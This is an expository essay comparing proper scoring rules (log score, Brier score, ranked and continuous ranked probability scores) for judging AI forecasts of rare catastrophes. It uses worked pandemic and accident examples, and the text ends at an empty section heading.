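# Local and distance-sensitive scoring rules for AI forecasts of rare catastrophes

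## Scoring rules, ordered outcomes and heavy tails

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a probability forecast and the outcome that followed, and returns a number. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their probabilities. Weather forecasters were the first to use scoring rules, and economists and psychologists took them up later. Machine-learning researchers now use them to rank human and AI forecasters and to train models, which means adjusting a model until its average score on past cases is as good as it can get. Scores can be written as rewards or losses; here they are losses, so lower is better.

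### Judging a probability

Suppose an AI system gives a 10% chance that some pandemic in the next decade will kill more than 10 million people, and none does. This outcome can't show whether 10% was the right forecast, because it would also be likely if the true chance were 1% or 30%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes this as a problem for training, because nobody knows the correct probability, only what happened in the single timeline we can observe. The experimenters imitated the problem with questions whose answers are numbers between 25 and 75. In one version, the model is trained on the number itself. In the other, the number sets the odds of a weighted coin toss, and the model is trained only on the result, 0 or 100.

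Judging forecasts fairly requires many questions and a score that takes the probability into account. Counting correct yes/no calls ignores the probability. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that two models that give the same event probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 make the same call with very different confidence.

Not every score that keeps the probability will do, though. The obvious candidate is the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Take a forecaster who really believes 10%. Reporting 10% costs 0.9 one time in ten and 0.1 the other nine, or 0.18 on average. Reporting zero costs 0.10 on average. The forecaster does better by lying, and the lie is a denial that the rare event can happen at all. Squaring the distance removes the temptation:

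- report 10%: 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09
- report 0%: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster's expected loss is lowest when it reports its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Let S(P, Q) be the expected loss of forecast P when outcomes follow the distribution Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea to I. J. Good in 1952.

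### Four scores

Good's own rule was the log score, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened:

log score = −ln p(y)

The log score is 0.69 if the forecast probability of the realised outcome was 50%, 2.30 if it was 10%, and infinite if it was zero. For a forecast density over a continuous quantity, the score uses the density at the outcome instead of the probability. Minimising the log score over a data set is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting statistical models and of training language models to predict text. The log score is local, meaning that the only part of the forecast it depends on is the probability or density at the realised outcome.

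The Brier score is the squared distance from the check above, with p the forecast probability and y equal to 1 or 0:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The binary Brier score never exceeds 1. A version for several categories adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes over all categories. With two categories, this version gives twice the binary score, so comparisons of published numbers need to account for which version was used.

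Neither score takes any notice of order. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the manual of a forecasting software package, gives a three-category example. If the third category happens, a forecast that put everything on the first scores exactly as badly as one that put everything on the second. The ranked probability score (RPS) brings order in by working with cumulative probabilities. Let F(k) be the forecast probability that the outcome falls in category k or lower, and let O(k) be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Then

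RPS = Σ (F(k) − O(k))², summed over the categories

For example, an AI system might forecast the death toll of a future pandemic using five bins: under 10 thousand, 10 to 100 thousand, 100 thousand to 1 million, 1 to 10 million, and over 10 million. The last bin is the catastrophe. The system gives the bins 25%, 30%, 25%, 15% and 5% (invented numbers), and the pandemic then kills 3 million people. Each of the four boundaries between bins defines a yes/no question about whether the death toll is above it.

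| Question | Forecast of "yes" | Answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 thousand deaths? | 0.25 | no | 0.0625 |
| At most 100 thousand? | 0.55 | no | 0.3025 |
| At most 1 million? | 0.80 | no | 0.6400 |
| At most 10 million? | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |

The RPS is the sum of the last column, 1.0075. The formula has a fifth term, but it is always zero because the probabilities of all the bins sum to 1. If the pandemic had killed 30 million people, only the bottom row would change, from 0.0025 to 0.9025, and the total would be 1.9075. The log score is −ln 0.15, or 1.90, for 3 million deaths and −ln 0.05, or 3.00, for 30 million, however the system spread the rest of its probability. The RPS does depend on that spread. It is distance-sensitive because probability close to the outcome lies on the wrong side of fewer boundaries than probability far away, and so adds less to the score.

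Now add more boundaries, until there is one at every number. The sum becomes an integral, and the result is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome y is at most x and 0 otherwise. At each x, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "at most x?", so the CRPS is the Brier score added up over every threshold. The RPS counted the four boundaries in the table equally, but the CRPS integrates over deaths, and the range from 1 million to 10 million is a thousand times as wide as the range from 1,000 to 10,000.

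A second formula gives the same number:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second gives credit for spread; without it, forecasters would do best by reporting only their median instead of their full distribution. Both terms are easy to estimate from samples, which helps when a model can generate numbers but has no formula for its own distribution. Gneiting and Raftery add that the CRPS is in the units of the outcome and reduces to the absolute error when the forecast is a single number, so a forecast of exactly 2 million deaths has a CRPS of 1 million deaths if 3 million people die. They also note that the CRPS is strictly proper only among distributions with a finite mean.

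### Expected excess loss

Even a perfect forecaster pays something. If an event has true probability q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event itself and does not depend on the forecast. For a 10% event it is 0.09. The first term is the expected excess loss, which is how much worse the forecast does on average than the true distribution would. It is zero only at p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. In the earlier check, it was the 0.01 difference between the two lines.

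The unavoidable part also makes average scores from different sets of questions hard to compare, because one set may have been more predictable. Gneiting and Raftery warn about this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* tests models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and compares each pair of models only on questions that both answered.

The same subtraction, S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q), works for every proper rule. In the table, lowercase p and q are the forecast and true probabilities, and F and G are the forecast and true cumulative distributions.

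| Score | Expected excess loss |
|---|---|
| Log score | Σ q(k) ln(q(k)/p(k)), the Kullback-Leibler divergence |
| Brier score | (p − q)² |
| RPS | Σ (F(k) − G(k))² |
| CRPS | ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx |

For a continuous quantity, the sum in the first row becomes an integral over densities. The log score's excess loss depends on ratios of probabilities, while the other three scores' excess losses depend on differences. The CRPS's excess loss stays the same if forecast and truth are swapped, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, whereas the Kullback-Leibler divergence generally changes.

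### Heavy tails

How much this matters for catastrophes depends on how large outcomes can get. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman compares people's heights with the populations of towns. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, but the largest US city in the 2000 census had at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

City sizes have a heavy tail, in which the chance of exceeding x falls like x to the power minus a. A smaller value of a, the tail exponent, means a heavier tail. Newman's estimate for US cities above 40,000 people is equivalent to a = 1.3. (The paper gives 2.3, which is the exponent of the density and is larger by one. Both exponents appear in the literature.) With a = 1.3, cities ten times as large are about twenty times as rare, whether one starts from 50,000 people or 500,000. Height does not follow this pattern,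 since nobody is twice the typical height. Small cities do not fit it either, and researchers choose different cut-offs for where the tail begins, according to *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026).

The exponent a also determines whether the distribution has a finite mean, which requires a above 1, and a finite variance, which requires a above 2. If a is below 1, any sample still has an average, but that average never converges as cases are added, because eventually one new case is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

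Pandemics may be in this last group. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than a thousand people. The median toll is 76 thousand, in the second of the five bins, and the mean is 4.9 million, in the fourth. Their fit to the tail above roughly 200 thousand deaths gives a = 0.62, so a toll ten times as large is only about four times as rare. The mean would be infinite if tolls had no upper limit, but no disease can kill more people than are alive. With that limit in the model, the mean is about 7 million.

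Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and found them compatible with a power law, but also with a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve). Simulated log-normal epidemics look just like the real ones. The record also has large gaps, with only one epidemic, the Black Death, between 735 and 1485. Corral is surely right that 72 patchy entries cannot determine the shape of the tail. But the log-normal he fits is also extremely broad, so under either distribution a forecaster has to allow for tolls far above the typical one.

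### Three kinds of AI judgment

The simplest forecast to ask an AI system for is a single probability, such as the probability that a pandemic will kill more than 10 million people by 2035. The single boundary leaves only two possible outcomes, so no wrong outcome is closer to the truth than another, and the RPS is the same as the Brier score.

The next kind of forecast is a set of probabilities over ordered bins, like the five above. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes how the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket split a continuous quantity into mutually exclusive bins and take bets on each bin separately.

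The third kind is a full distribution over a number. The forecasting site Metaculus asks for one in its tournaments for AI bots, alongside yes/no and multiple-choice questions. A language model can also supply a distribution without stating it, because it writes numbers digit by digit and assigns a probability to every possible next digit. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) uses these probabilities to train models on either likelihood or the CRPS. For example, the chance that a three-digit number is at most 427 is the chance that the first digit is below 4, plus the chance of a 4 followed by a digit below 2, plus the chance of 42 followed by a digit no higher than 7. One pass of the model along the digits of 427 gives every probability in that sum, so computing the cumulative distribution needed for the CRPS takes little computation.

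A full distribution determines the five bin probabilities, which in turn determine the chance of passing 10 million deaths. Neither step can be reversed. For example, the top bin runs from 10 million deaths to everyone on Earth, and a binned forecast doesn't specify where in that range the probability lies.

### Where propriety stops helping

If the true distribution has a finite mean, a forecaster who knew it would report it under any of the four scores. With unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent the true distribution would learn it by training on any of the scores suited to its kind of forecast.

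Forecasts of catastrophes meet neither condition. The lack of data is the more obvious problem. An event with a 1% chance each year has about a 60% chance of not happening in fifty years. If it doesn't happen, a forecaster who said zero every year would get a perfect score under both the log score and the Brier score, and would beat one who gave the correct 1%.

The other condition almost never holds. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, observe that real forecasts rarely equal the true distribution, because the model is wrong or the world has changed since training. Propriety guarantees that the true distribution scores better on average than any other forecast, but it does not determine how two wrong forecasts should rank. Waghmare and Ziegel write that different proper rules can rank such forecasts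 differently even with an infinite amount of data.

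## How the two rules treat near misses

Suppose three AI systems forecast the pandemic from the five-bin example. The pandemic kills 30 million people, so the outcome falls in the top bin. The forecasts below are invented.

| Forecast | Under 10 thousand | 10 to 100 thousand | 100 thousand to 1 million | 1 to 10 million | Over 10 million | Log score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 15% | 13% | 2% | 3.91 | 2.42 |
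| B | 90% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 3.91 | 3.61 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 0% | infinite | 1.56 |

A and B both gave the catastrophe 2%, so their log scores are equal. A has a much better RPS, because B had nearly all its probability on the mildest bin. Forecast C gave the catastrophe 0%, so its log score is infinite, but it has the best RPS of the three.

When the outcome falls in the top bin, the RPS is the sum of the squared cumulative probabilities at the four boundaries, which is 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.72 + 0.96 for A and 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 1.00 for C. C does 0.04 worse than A at the boundary between the catastrophe and everything else, but 0.90 better across the other three boundaries combined.

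### Why only the log score is local

Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved in 1966 that, with more than two possible outcomes, the log score and its constant multiples are the only proper scoring rules that depend solely on the probability given to the outcome that happened. The result is usually named after José Bernardo, who came to it from the design of experiments. In *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), Bernardo starts from the problem that scientists rarely have a clear idea of how useful their results will be. He treats the scientist's report as the decision and asks what score it should earn.

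A later essay with the same title, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, states the answer in general form. Written as a loss, a strictly proper, local and smooth score must be

−A ln q(y) + B(y)

where q(y) is the forecast probability or density at the outcome and A is a positive constant. B(y) depends only on the outcome, so it adds the same amount to every forecaster's score and can't change a ranking.

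McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives a short proof. Let f(p) be the loss when the realised outcome had forecast probability p. Take a forecaster whose honest probabilities for three outcomes are p₁, p₂ and p₃, and suppose it shifts a tiny amount ε from the second to the first. Its expected loss changes by

ε × (p₁f′(p₁) − p₂f′(p₂))

If the bracket were not zero, a small shift in one direction or the other would lower the expected loss, so an honest forecast would not minimize it. So p₁f′(p₁) must equal p₂f′(p₂) for every pair of probabilities that sum to less than 1. This means p × f′(p) is the same constant for every p, so f must be a multiple of the logarithm, plus a constant.

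The argument fails with two outcomes because their probabilities must sum to 1, so the condition only links p with 1 − p. The Brier score meets this condition because f(p) = (1 − p)² gives p × f′(p) = −2p(1 − p), which is the same for p and 1 − p. The Brier score is therefore as local as the log score on a yes/no question, since the probability of the actual outcome determines the probability of the other. The dispute between locality and distance arises only with three or more outcomes.

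For densities there is a way around the theorem. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules*, let the score depend on derivatives of the density at the outcome as well as on its height. They found proper rules of every even order (the order is the highest derivative used) and none of odd order. The simplest, the Hyvärinen score, uses the first two derivatives:

q″(y)/q(y) − ½ (q′(y)/q(y))²

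Multiplying q by a constant leaves both ratios unchanged. Statisticians like this property because some models give the shape of a density but make it very hard to compute the constant that brings its total to 1, but it is a serious drawback for forecasts of catastrophes. A forecaster could divide its density by a thousand everywhere above 12 million deaths, with a smooth join just below, and its Hyvärinen score for a pandemic of 30 million deaths would not change. The score would change only if the death toll fell in the stretch where the density drops. According to *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014), every local proper rule in this wider sense is a linear combination of the log score and a rule that does not depend on the constant. A local score therefore still needs to include the log score to reflect how much probability lies in the tail.

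### What counts as near

The RPS comes from meteorology, where Edward Epstein proposed it in 1969 for forecasts of ranked categories. In 1970, Allan Murphy compared it with the Brier score and recommended that forecasters at least use it alongside the Brier score when the categories have an order. That same year, Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein gave the definition of distance that later writers rely on and a family of strictly proper rules that satisfy it.

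His definition compares two forecasts at each boundary. One is more distant from the outcome than the other if it has at least as much probability on the wrong side of every boundary, and more on the wrong side of at least one. A rule is sensitive to distance if it always gives the more distant forecast a worse score. The RPS meets this definition because each of its terms grows with the probability on the wrong side of a boundary.

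Forecast B is more distant from the top bin than forecast A. Its cumulative probabilities are 90%, 95%, 97% and 98%, against 50%, 70%, 85% and 98% for A, so any distance-sensitive rule must rank A ahead of B. The definition does not determine whether A or C ranks higher, because C has less probability on the wrong side of three boundaries and more on the wrong side of the fourth. The RPS ranks C ahead of A because it gives the four boundaries equal weight. The top boundary would need about 23 times the weight of each of the others for A to rank ahead of C.

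People often describe the RPS and the CRPS as giving credit for probability close to the outcome. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, disputes this. Staël von Holstein himself called his definition rather restrictive, Du notes, and under an alternative definition of Murphy's the RPS is not sensitive to distance. A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the pandemic kills 500,000 people, which is the middle bin, and compare two new forecasts:

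- D: 0%, 95%, 5%, 0%, 0%. The RPS is 0.90.
- E: 40%, 10%, 0%, 10%, 40%. The RPS is 0.82.

D puts some probability on the right bin and the rest on the bin next to it. E puts none on the right bin and 80% on the two bins furthest away, yet it scores better. D's error is all at one boundary, where squaring gives it a large penalty, while E has moderate errors at four boundaries. The definition doesn't rank the two, because E is worse than D at some boundaries and better at another.

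Du's example for the CRPS uses two forecasts with the same two-peaked shape but different centres. When the outcome falls between the first forecast's peaks, where its density is zero, and on a peak of the second, the CRPS ranks the first forecast ahead. Any forecast gets its best (lowest) CRPS when the outcome falls at its median, even if its density there is zero. Du remarks that the developer of the first forecast would have to hope for an outcome to which the forecast gave no probability.

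This particular problem does not arise when the outcome is in the top bin, because all the other bins are below it. Putting more probability within one or two bins of the outcome is then the same as putting less below the corresponding boundary. So for catastrophes at the top of the scale, Staël von Holstein's definition agrees with the ordinary meaning of "near".

Du's more general complaint does apply there. He calls a score "implausible" if, for any ratio, however large, a forecast can give the outcome that many times the probability another forecast gave it and still score worse. He shows that this is true of the CRPS and two other well-known families of scores. Forecasts A and C show the same thing for the RPS. Any continuous score that isn't local must produce some such reversals, because if two forecasts give the outcome equal probability but score differently, the worse-scoring one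 can give the outcome very slightly more probability and still score worse. Du adds that the reversals can be arbitrarily large.

Such reversals also happen in practice. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes university exams in which students assign a probability to each of four answers. The instructors used the log score, but Bickel recalculated five years of midterms under the quadratic score, which ranks students the same way as the Brier score. On a typical question, about 6% of students would have scored below a classmate despite giving the correct answer a higher probability. On one question, over 28% of students were involved in such a reversal.

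### The case for locality

McCutcheon uses a thought experiment to argue that a score should ignore the probabilities a forecaster gave to outcomes that didn't happen. Someone tosses a coin, and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Both may be biased. Amy and Beatrice agree that heads has a 70% chance, but Amy thinks the die has a one-third chance of landing on six, while Beatrice thinks the chance is one half. The coin lands heads. Under the Brier score for the three possible results (heads, tails then six, tails then another number), Amy does worse than Beatrice only because they disagreed about a die that nobody rolled.

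Forecasts A and B agreed on the chance of more than 10 million deaths and differed only about how bad the pandemic would be if deaths stayed below that number. Deaths exceeded it, so the outcome didn't test their disagreement. In Bayesian terms, an outcome multiplies the odds between two forecasts by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Here that ratio is 0.02/0.02, or 1, so the pandemic is no evidence for A over B.

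I think most people would still trust A more, and that is reasonable. Large and very large pandemics have causes in common, so a forecast that gives 5 million deaths almost no chance looks like it came from a bad model. But this background knowledge about pandemics was available before the outcome, and anyone can use it without building it into the score.

Locality also has a practical advantage. The log score of a sequence of events is the sum of the log scores of its steps, as long as each step's probability is conditional on the earlier ones. An AI system could forecast whether a new virus will spread between humans, then whether it will leave its country of origin, then how many people it will kill, and its total log score would be the same as for a single forecast of the whole sequence. Brier scores don't add up this way. In McCutcheon's example, one forecaster gives rain a 1/2 chance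 in both New York and Tokyo, and the other gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both. The second forecaster does better when the two cities' Brier scores are added (0.48 to 0.50, where lower is better), but the first does better when the four joint outcomes are scored together (0.75 to 0.84).

### The dispute over football forecasts

Some researchers defend distance-sensitive rules. Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009), in *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation*, object that the usual scores ignore the order of events even when they have one, and construct large families of strictly proper rules that take it into account. Constantinou and Fenton (2012) made the argument for football, where a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. They invented five matches, each with a result and a pair of forecasts,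 and argued from general considerations that one forecast in each pair was better. Of the scores they tried, only the ranked probability score (RPS) ranked that forecast higher in all five matches.

Constantinou and Fenton's most contentious example is a match that ended in a home win. The first forecast gave a home win, draw and away win probabilities of 57%, 33% and 10%, and the second gave 60%, 20% and 20%. They favoured the first, although it gave the actual result less probability, because it was "more indicative of a home win". They added that it would have been more useful to a gambler betting against an away win. The RPS also ranks the first forecast slightly better, at 0.195 against 0.200, where lower is better.

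Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that one result can't settle which forecast was better. C, too, may have been an excellent forecast that was very unlucky, if the true chance of more than 10 million deaths was tiny. Wheatcroft recommends scoring the probability of an away win, which is the forecast the gambler uses, as a separate yes/no question.

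Wheatcroft then tests how quickly each score identifies a perfect forecaster. In his first experiment, each simulated match takes its true probabilities from one of the two forecasts in a Constantinou–Fenton pair, chosen at random. The perfect forecaster always reports the true probabilities, while its rival reports the other forecast in the pair. Wheatcroft counts how often the perfect forecaster has the better average score after a given number of matches. The log score generally does at least as well as its competitors, and on one pair the RPS does much worse than both the log score and the Brier score.

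The two forecasts in that pair are 60%, 25%, 15% and 60%, 15%, 25%. The RPS compares them at two boundaries, and they agree at the first. They differ only at the second, between away wins and everything else, so the RPS favors the first forecast by the same amount after a draw as after a home win. Under the log score, draws are evidence for the first forecast and away wins are evidence for the second. Because the RPS uses cumulative probabilities, it loses some of the information in the results.

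The second experiment, which is more realistic, used bookmakers' odds for more than 30,000 English matches, which Wheatcroft converted into probabilities. He repeatedly picked one set of probabilities as the truth, simulated a result from it, and picked another set within a chosen distance as the imperfect forecast. When the two sets were very similar, the log score identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. When they differed more, the log score still tended to do best, and the other two generally did not differ significantly.

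The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem of statistics, makes these results less surprising. It implies that when one of two candidates is known to be exactly right, comparing likelihoods is the most reliable way to find it, and the difference in log scores is a comparison of likelihoods. Wheatcroft's experiments show how much less reliable the other scores are, which is useful to know when data are scarce. They don't show which score is best when every forecaster is wrong, as is always the case with forecasts of catastrophes, and he leaves that question for future work.

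### What the scores measure

The dispute is easier to settle once the purpose of the score is clear. One possible purpose is to measure information. If a forecast's average log score is 0.69 lower than a rival's (the natural logarithm of 2, or one bit), the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes is twice the rival's. The probabilities that either forecast gave to other outcomes don't affect the comparison.

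The log score also measures how fast a gambler's money grows. Under John Kelly's strategy, a gambler divides all her wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to her forecast probabilities p. If outcome y happens and the odds implied a probability m(y) for it, her wealth is multiplied by p(y)/m(y), so its logarithm changes by ln p(y) − ln m(y). If two gamblers start with the same wealth and face the same odds, the ratio of their final fortunes depends only on the difference between their total log scores.

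Suppose the odds on the top bin imply a 5% chance, so a winning bet pays twenty times the stake. After the pandemic, gamblers who followed A and B each have 40% of their original wealth, while C's follower is bankrupt and can't bet again. A's follower loses all of the 13% staked on the next bin down, just as B's follower loses all of the 90% staked on the mildest bin.

I think scores like the CRPS have a natural meaning for people making decisions, though Du concludes that they lack a comparably direct one. Parry and colleagues point out that any decision problem yields a proper score, which is the loss that results from taking the best action according to the forecast. The simplest such problem is the cost-loss situation, which Wilks's *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* traces to a 1950 paper by Thompson. A user can pay C for protection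 against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L, and protection is worthwhile if the probability of the event is above C/L.

Suppose that L is 1 and that users' costs c are spread evenly between 0 and 1. All users receive the forecast p, and those with c below p buy protection.

- If the event happens, the users with c above p have no protection, and each loses 1 − c more than if they had bought it. Averaged over all users, this is (1 − p)²/2.
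- If it doesn't happen, the users with c below p have each spent c for nothing. The average is p²/2.

Both are half the Brier score, so the Brier score measures the average regret of a population of users who act at different probabilities. The RPS adds up this regret over one such population for each boundary, and the CRPS does the same over one for every possible value of the outcome.

This explains why the RPS gives forecast C credit. For example, one user might be a hospital network that should add beds if the chance of more than 1 million deaths is above 25%. Forecast C gave that event a 40% chance, compared with 15% for A and 3% for B, so only C would have led the network to add the beds it turned out to need. The RPS's imaginary population includes many users like this one, who benefit from C's near miss.

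C harms users who would act on a 2% chance of more than 10 million deaths but not on a zero chance. If users' costs of protection, as a share of the loss prevented, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these users are only 2% of those at the top boundary, so C's zero adds just 0.04 to its score. But protection against catastrophes usually costs little compared with the loss it prevents. A government that could spend $1 billion to avoid a $100 billion loss should act on any probability above 1%, so it would have acted on forecast A or B but not on C. An even spread includes very few such governments, though they may be nearly all the users who matter for a catastrophe.

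### When a near miss deserves credit

The value of putting 40% on the bin below the catastrophe depends on what people would have done with the forecast. Vaccine factories and hospital beds prepared for 5 million deaths also save lives when the toll reaches 30 million. When preparations carry over like this, a score that gives no credit for warning of a smaller disaster ignores a useful part of the forecast. Giving that credit is safest when the forecasts being compared also gave the catastrophe itself a realistic probability. A and B gave it the same probability, so the RPS reasonably breaks the tie in favour of A.

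Uncertainty about the outcome is a weaker reason for giving credit. If the official toll is 10.2 million and could easily be off by a million, it seems harsh to treat the bin below as wrong. Du deals with this by keeping the log score and combining the forecast with the distribution of measurement errors, so that some of the probability just below the boundary counts towards the outcome above it. This gives credit only for misses as small as the errors, so it would have added almost nothing to C's score when the toll was 30 million.

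Near-miss credit is dangerous when the top category differs in kind from those below it. Suppose the five bins described the damage from an accident with an AI system, from a brief outage to a permanent loss of human control. A forecast that put 40% on a severe but recoverable accident and nothing on the permanent one would be one bin away from the truth in the worst case. But no one can rebuild after a permanent loss of control, and the measures that would prevent it may differ from those that limit an outage. The RPS counts the two top bins as neighbours only because someone listed them next to each other. (The CRPS has a related problem with numbers, since its distances depend on the units.)

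Wheatcroft's advice to the gambler applies here too. If an important decision depends on whether deaths pass 10 million, evaluators should score that question separately, whatever they do with the full forecast. Under the log score, A and B each get 3.91 and C's score is infinite. Under the Brier score, A and B each get 0.96 and C gets 1.00. Separate scoring stops C from gaining on its other bins, a gain that would have rewarded a model in training for the same omission. However, the Brier score still penalizes C's 0% only slightly more than the 2% from A and B.

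## What each rule charges for misjudging a small probability

On the yes-or-no question of whether a catastrophe will happen, the log score and the Brier score are both local, but their penalties grow at different rates as the error grows. This difference also matters for full distributions, because the CRPS is built from Brier scores. Wherever a forecast understates the chance of exceeding some very high number, the CRPS penalizes the error at the Brier score's rate.

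Suppose an AI system forecasts whether each of many chemical plants will have a major accident within ten years. The true probability is 1% at every plant, and accidents are independent.

| Forecast | Log score if accident | Log score if none | Expected excess loss, log | Expected excess loss, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 0 | infinite | 0.000100 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.0141 | 0.000081 |
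| 1% | 4.61 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 3.91 | 0.020 | 0.0031 | 0.000100 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.105 | 0.0713 | 0.0081 |

On average, the log score penalizes the tenfold overestimate five times as heavily as the tenfold underestimate, and the Brier score penalizes it a hundred times as heavily.

The log score is known for punishing forecasters who dismiss a risk, but it can penalize a tenfold overestimate of a small risk more than a tenfold underestimate. Suppose ten of 1,000 plants have accidents, and a correct forecaster gives each plant a 1% chance. Compared with that forecaster, a system that always forecasts 0.1% has a total penalty 23.0 higher on the ten plants with accidents and 9.0 lower on the other 990. A system that always forecasts 10% has a total penalty 23.0 lower on the plants with accidents but 94.4 higher on the others, because the small extra penalty for a false alarm applies 990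 times.

The raw numbers in the two right-hand columns aren't comparable, because a proper score stays proper when multiplied by a constant. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, suggests a common scale that gives certainty about the right answer one fixed score under every rule and complete ignorance another. Before rescaling, these two scores for a yes/no question are 0.69 apart under the log score and 0.25 apart under the Brier score. As a share of that distance, the penalty for the 10% forecast is 10.3% under the log score and 3.2% under the Brier score. For the 0.1% forecast, it is 2.0% and 0.03%. On this scale, the log score penalizes the overestimate about three times as much as the Brier score does, and the underestimate about sixty times as much.

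### A formula for small probabilities

From here on, p is the true probability and the forecast is m times p, so m = 0.1 is a tenfold underestimate. The expected excess log score is

p ln(p/(mp)) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − mp))

The first term equals −p ln m. When both probabilities are small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln(1 − mp) is close to −mp, so the second term is close to mp − p. Adding them gives

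expected excess log score ≈ p(m − 1 − ln m)

The Brier score needs no approximation:

expected excess Brier score = p²(m − 1)²

The bracket in the log formula is 1.40 for m = 0.1 and 6.70 for m = 10. With p at 1%, the formula gives 0.0140 and 0.0670, close to the exact values in the table.

For a given relative error in forecasting a rare event, the expected penalty is proportional to the event's probability p under the log score and to p² under the Brier score. If the event becomes ten times rarer, the penalty falls to a tenth under the log score and a hundredth under the Brier score. For an event with a probability of one in 100,000, a tenfold underestimate has an expected penalty of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ under the log score and 8 × 10⁻¹¹ under the Brier score.

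The Brier score's penalty for an underestimate never exceeds p², however extreme the underestimate. The log score's penalty has no limit, but it rises by only about 2.3p for every further factor of ten. For a 1% risk, the log score penalises a forecast of 10% as much on average as a forecast of about one in 340,000, so it may not favour overestimates as strongly as people who choose it for that reason hope.

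### Which error is worse

The log score penalises underestimating a small probability more than overestimating it when the errors are equal in absolute size, but less when they are equal in ratio. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that for errors of equal absolute size the log score favours the forecast closer to 50%, which he describes as rewarding caution, while the Brier score penalises both equally. If the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 0.5% adds 0.0019 to the expected penalty under the log score, and a forecast of 1.5% adds 0.0010. Both add 0.000025 under the Brier score. A forecast of 2%, which is double the true probability, adds 0.0031 under the log score, more than the forecast of 0.5%, which is half of it.

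A third comparison is more useful for choosing between two given forecasters. Suppose one says 0.1%, the other says 1%, and one of them is right. If the truth is 1%, the wrong forecaster's expected excess log score is 0.0141. If the truth is 0.1%, it is 0.0067. So for this pair, the log score penalizes underestimating the risk about twice as much as overestimating it. The expected excess Brier score is 0.000081 in both cases.

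Some theorists count that symmetry in the Brier score's favour. According to Bickel, Savage showed in 1971 that the quadratic rule is the only one with a symmetric loss on yes/no questions, and Selten later made symmetry a requirement for a good score. That requirement is reasonable when neither mistake is worse than the other, which is rarely true of catastrophes.

In *The problem with the Brier score*, Stephen Jewson, a specialist in weather risk, objects to how the score treats small probabilities. The score ranks a forecast of zero ahead of any forecast more than twice the true probability. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, for example, zero beats 1 in 400, and if the probability is 1 in 10, zero beats 1 in 4. Jewson thinks this is plainly the wrong way round, because the zero forecast rules out something that does happen, while the other is a decent attempt at a small number.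 He concludes that meteorologists should replace the Brier score with likelihood.

Jewson admits that his argument rests on intuition, and he limits it to users who can't say in advance what decisions they will make. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 1,000. Among the cost-loss users of the previous section, a forecast of 1 in 400 misleads those whose threshold for acting is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 400, while a forecast of zero misleads everyone whose threshold is below 1 in 1,000. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the forecast of zero does less harm. Jewson's ranking is right if many decisions depend on very small probabilities, and with catastrophes many do. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) similarly advises that the log score makes sense for someone who cares about telling very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

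### How many questions it takes

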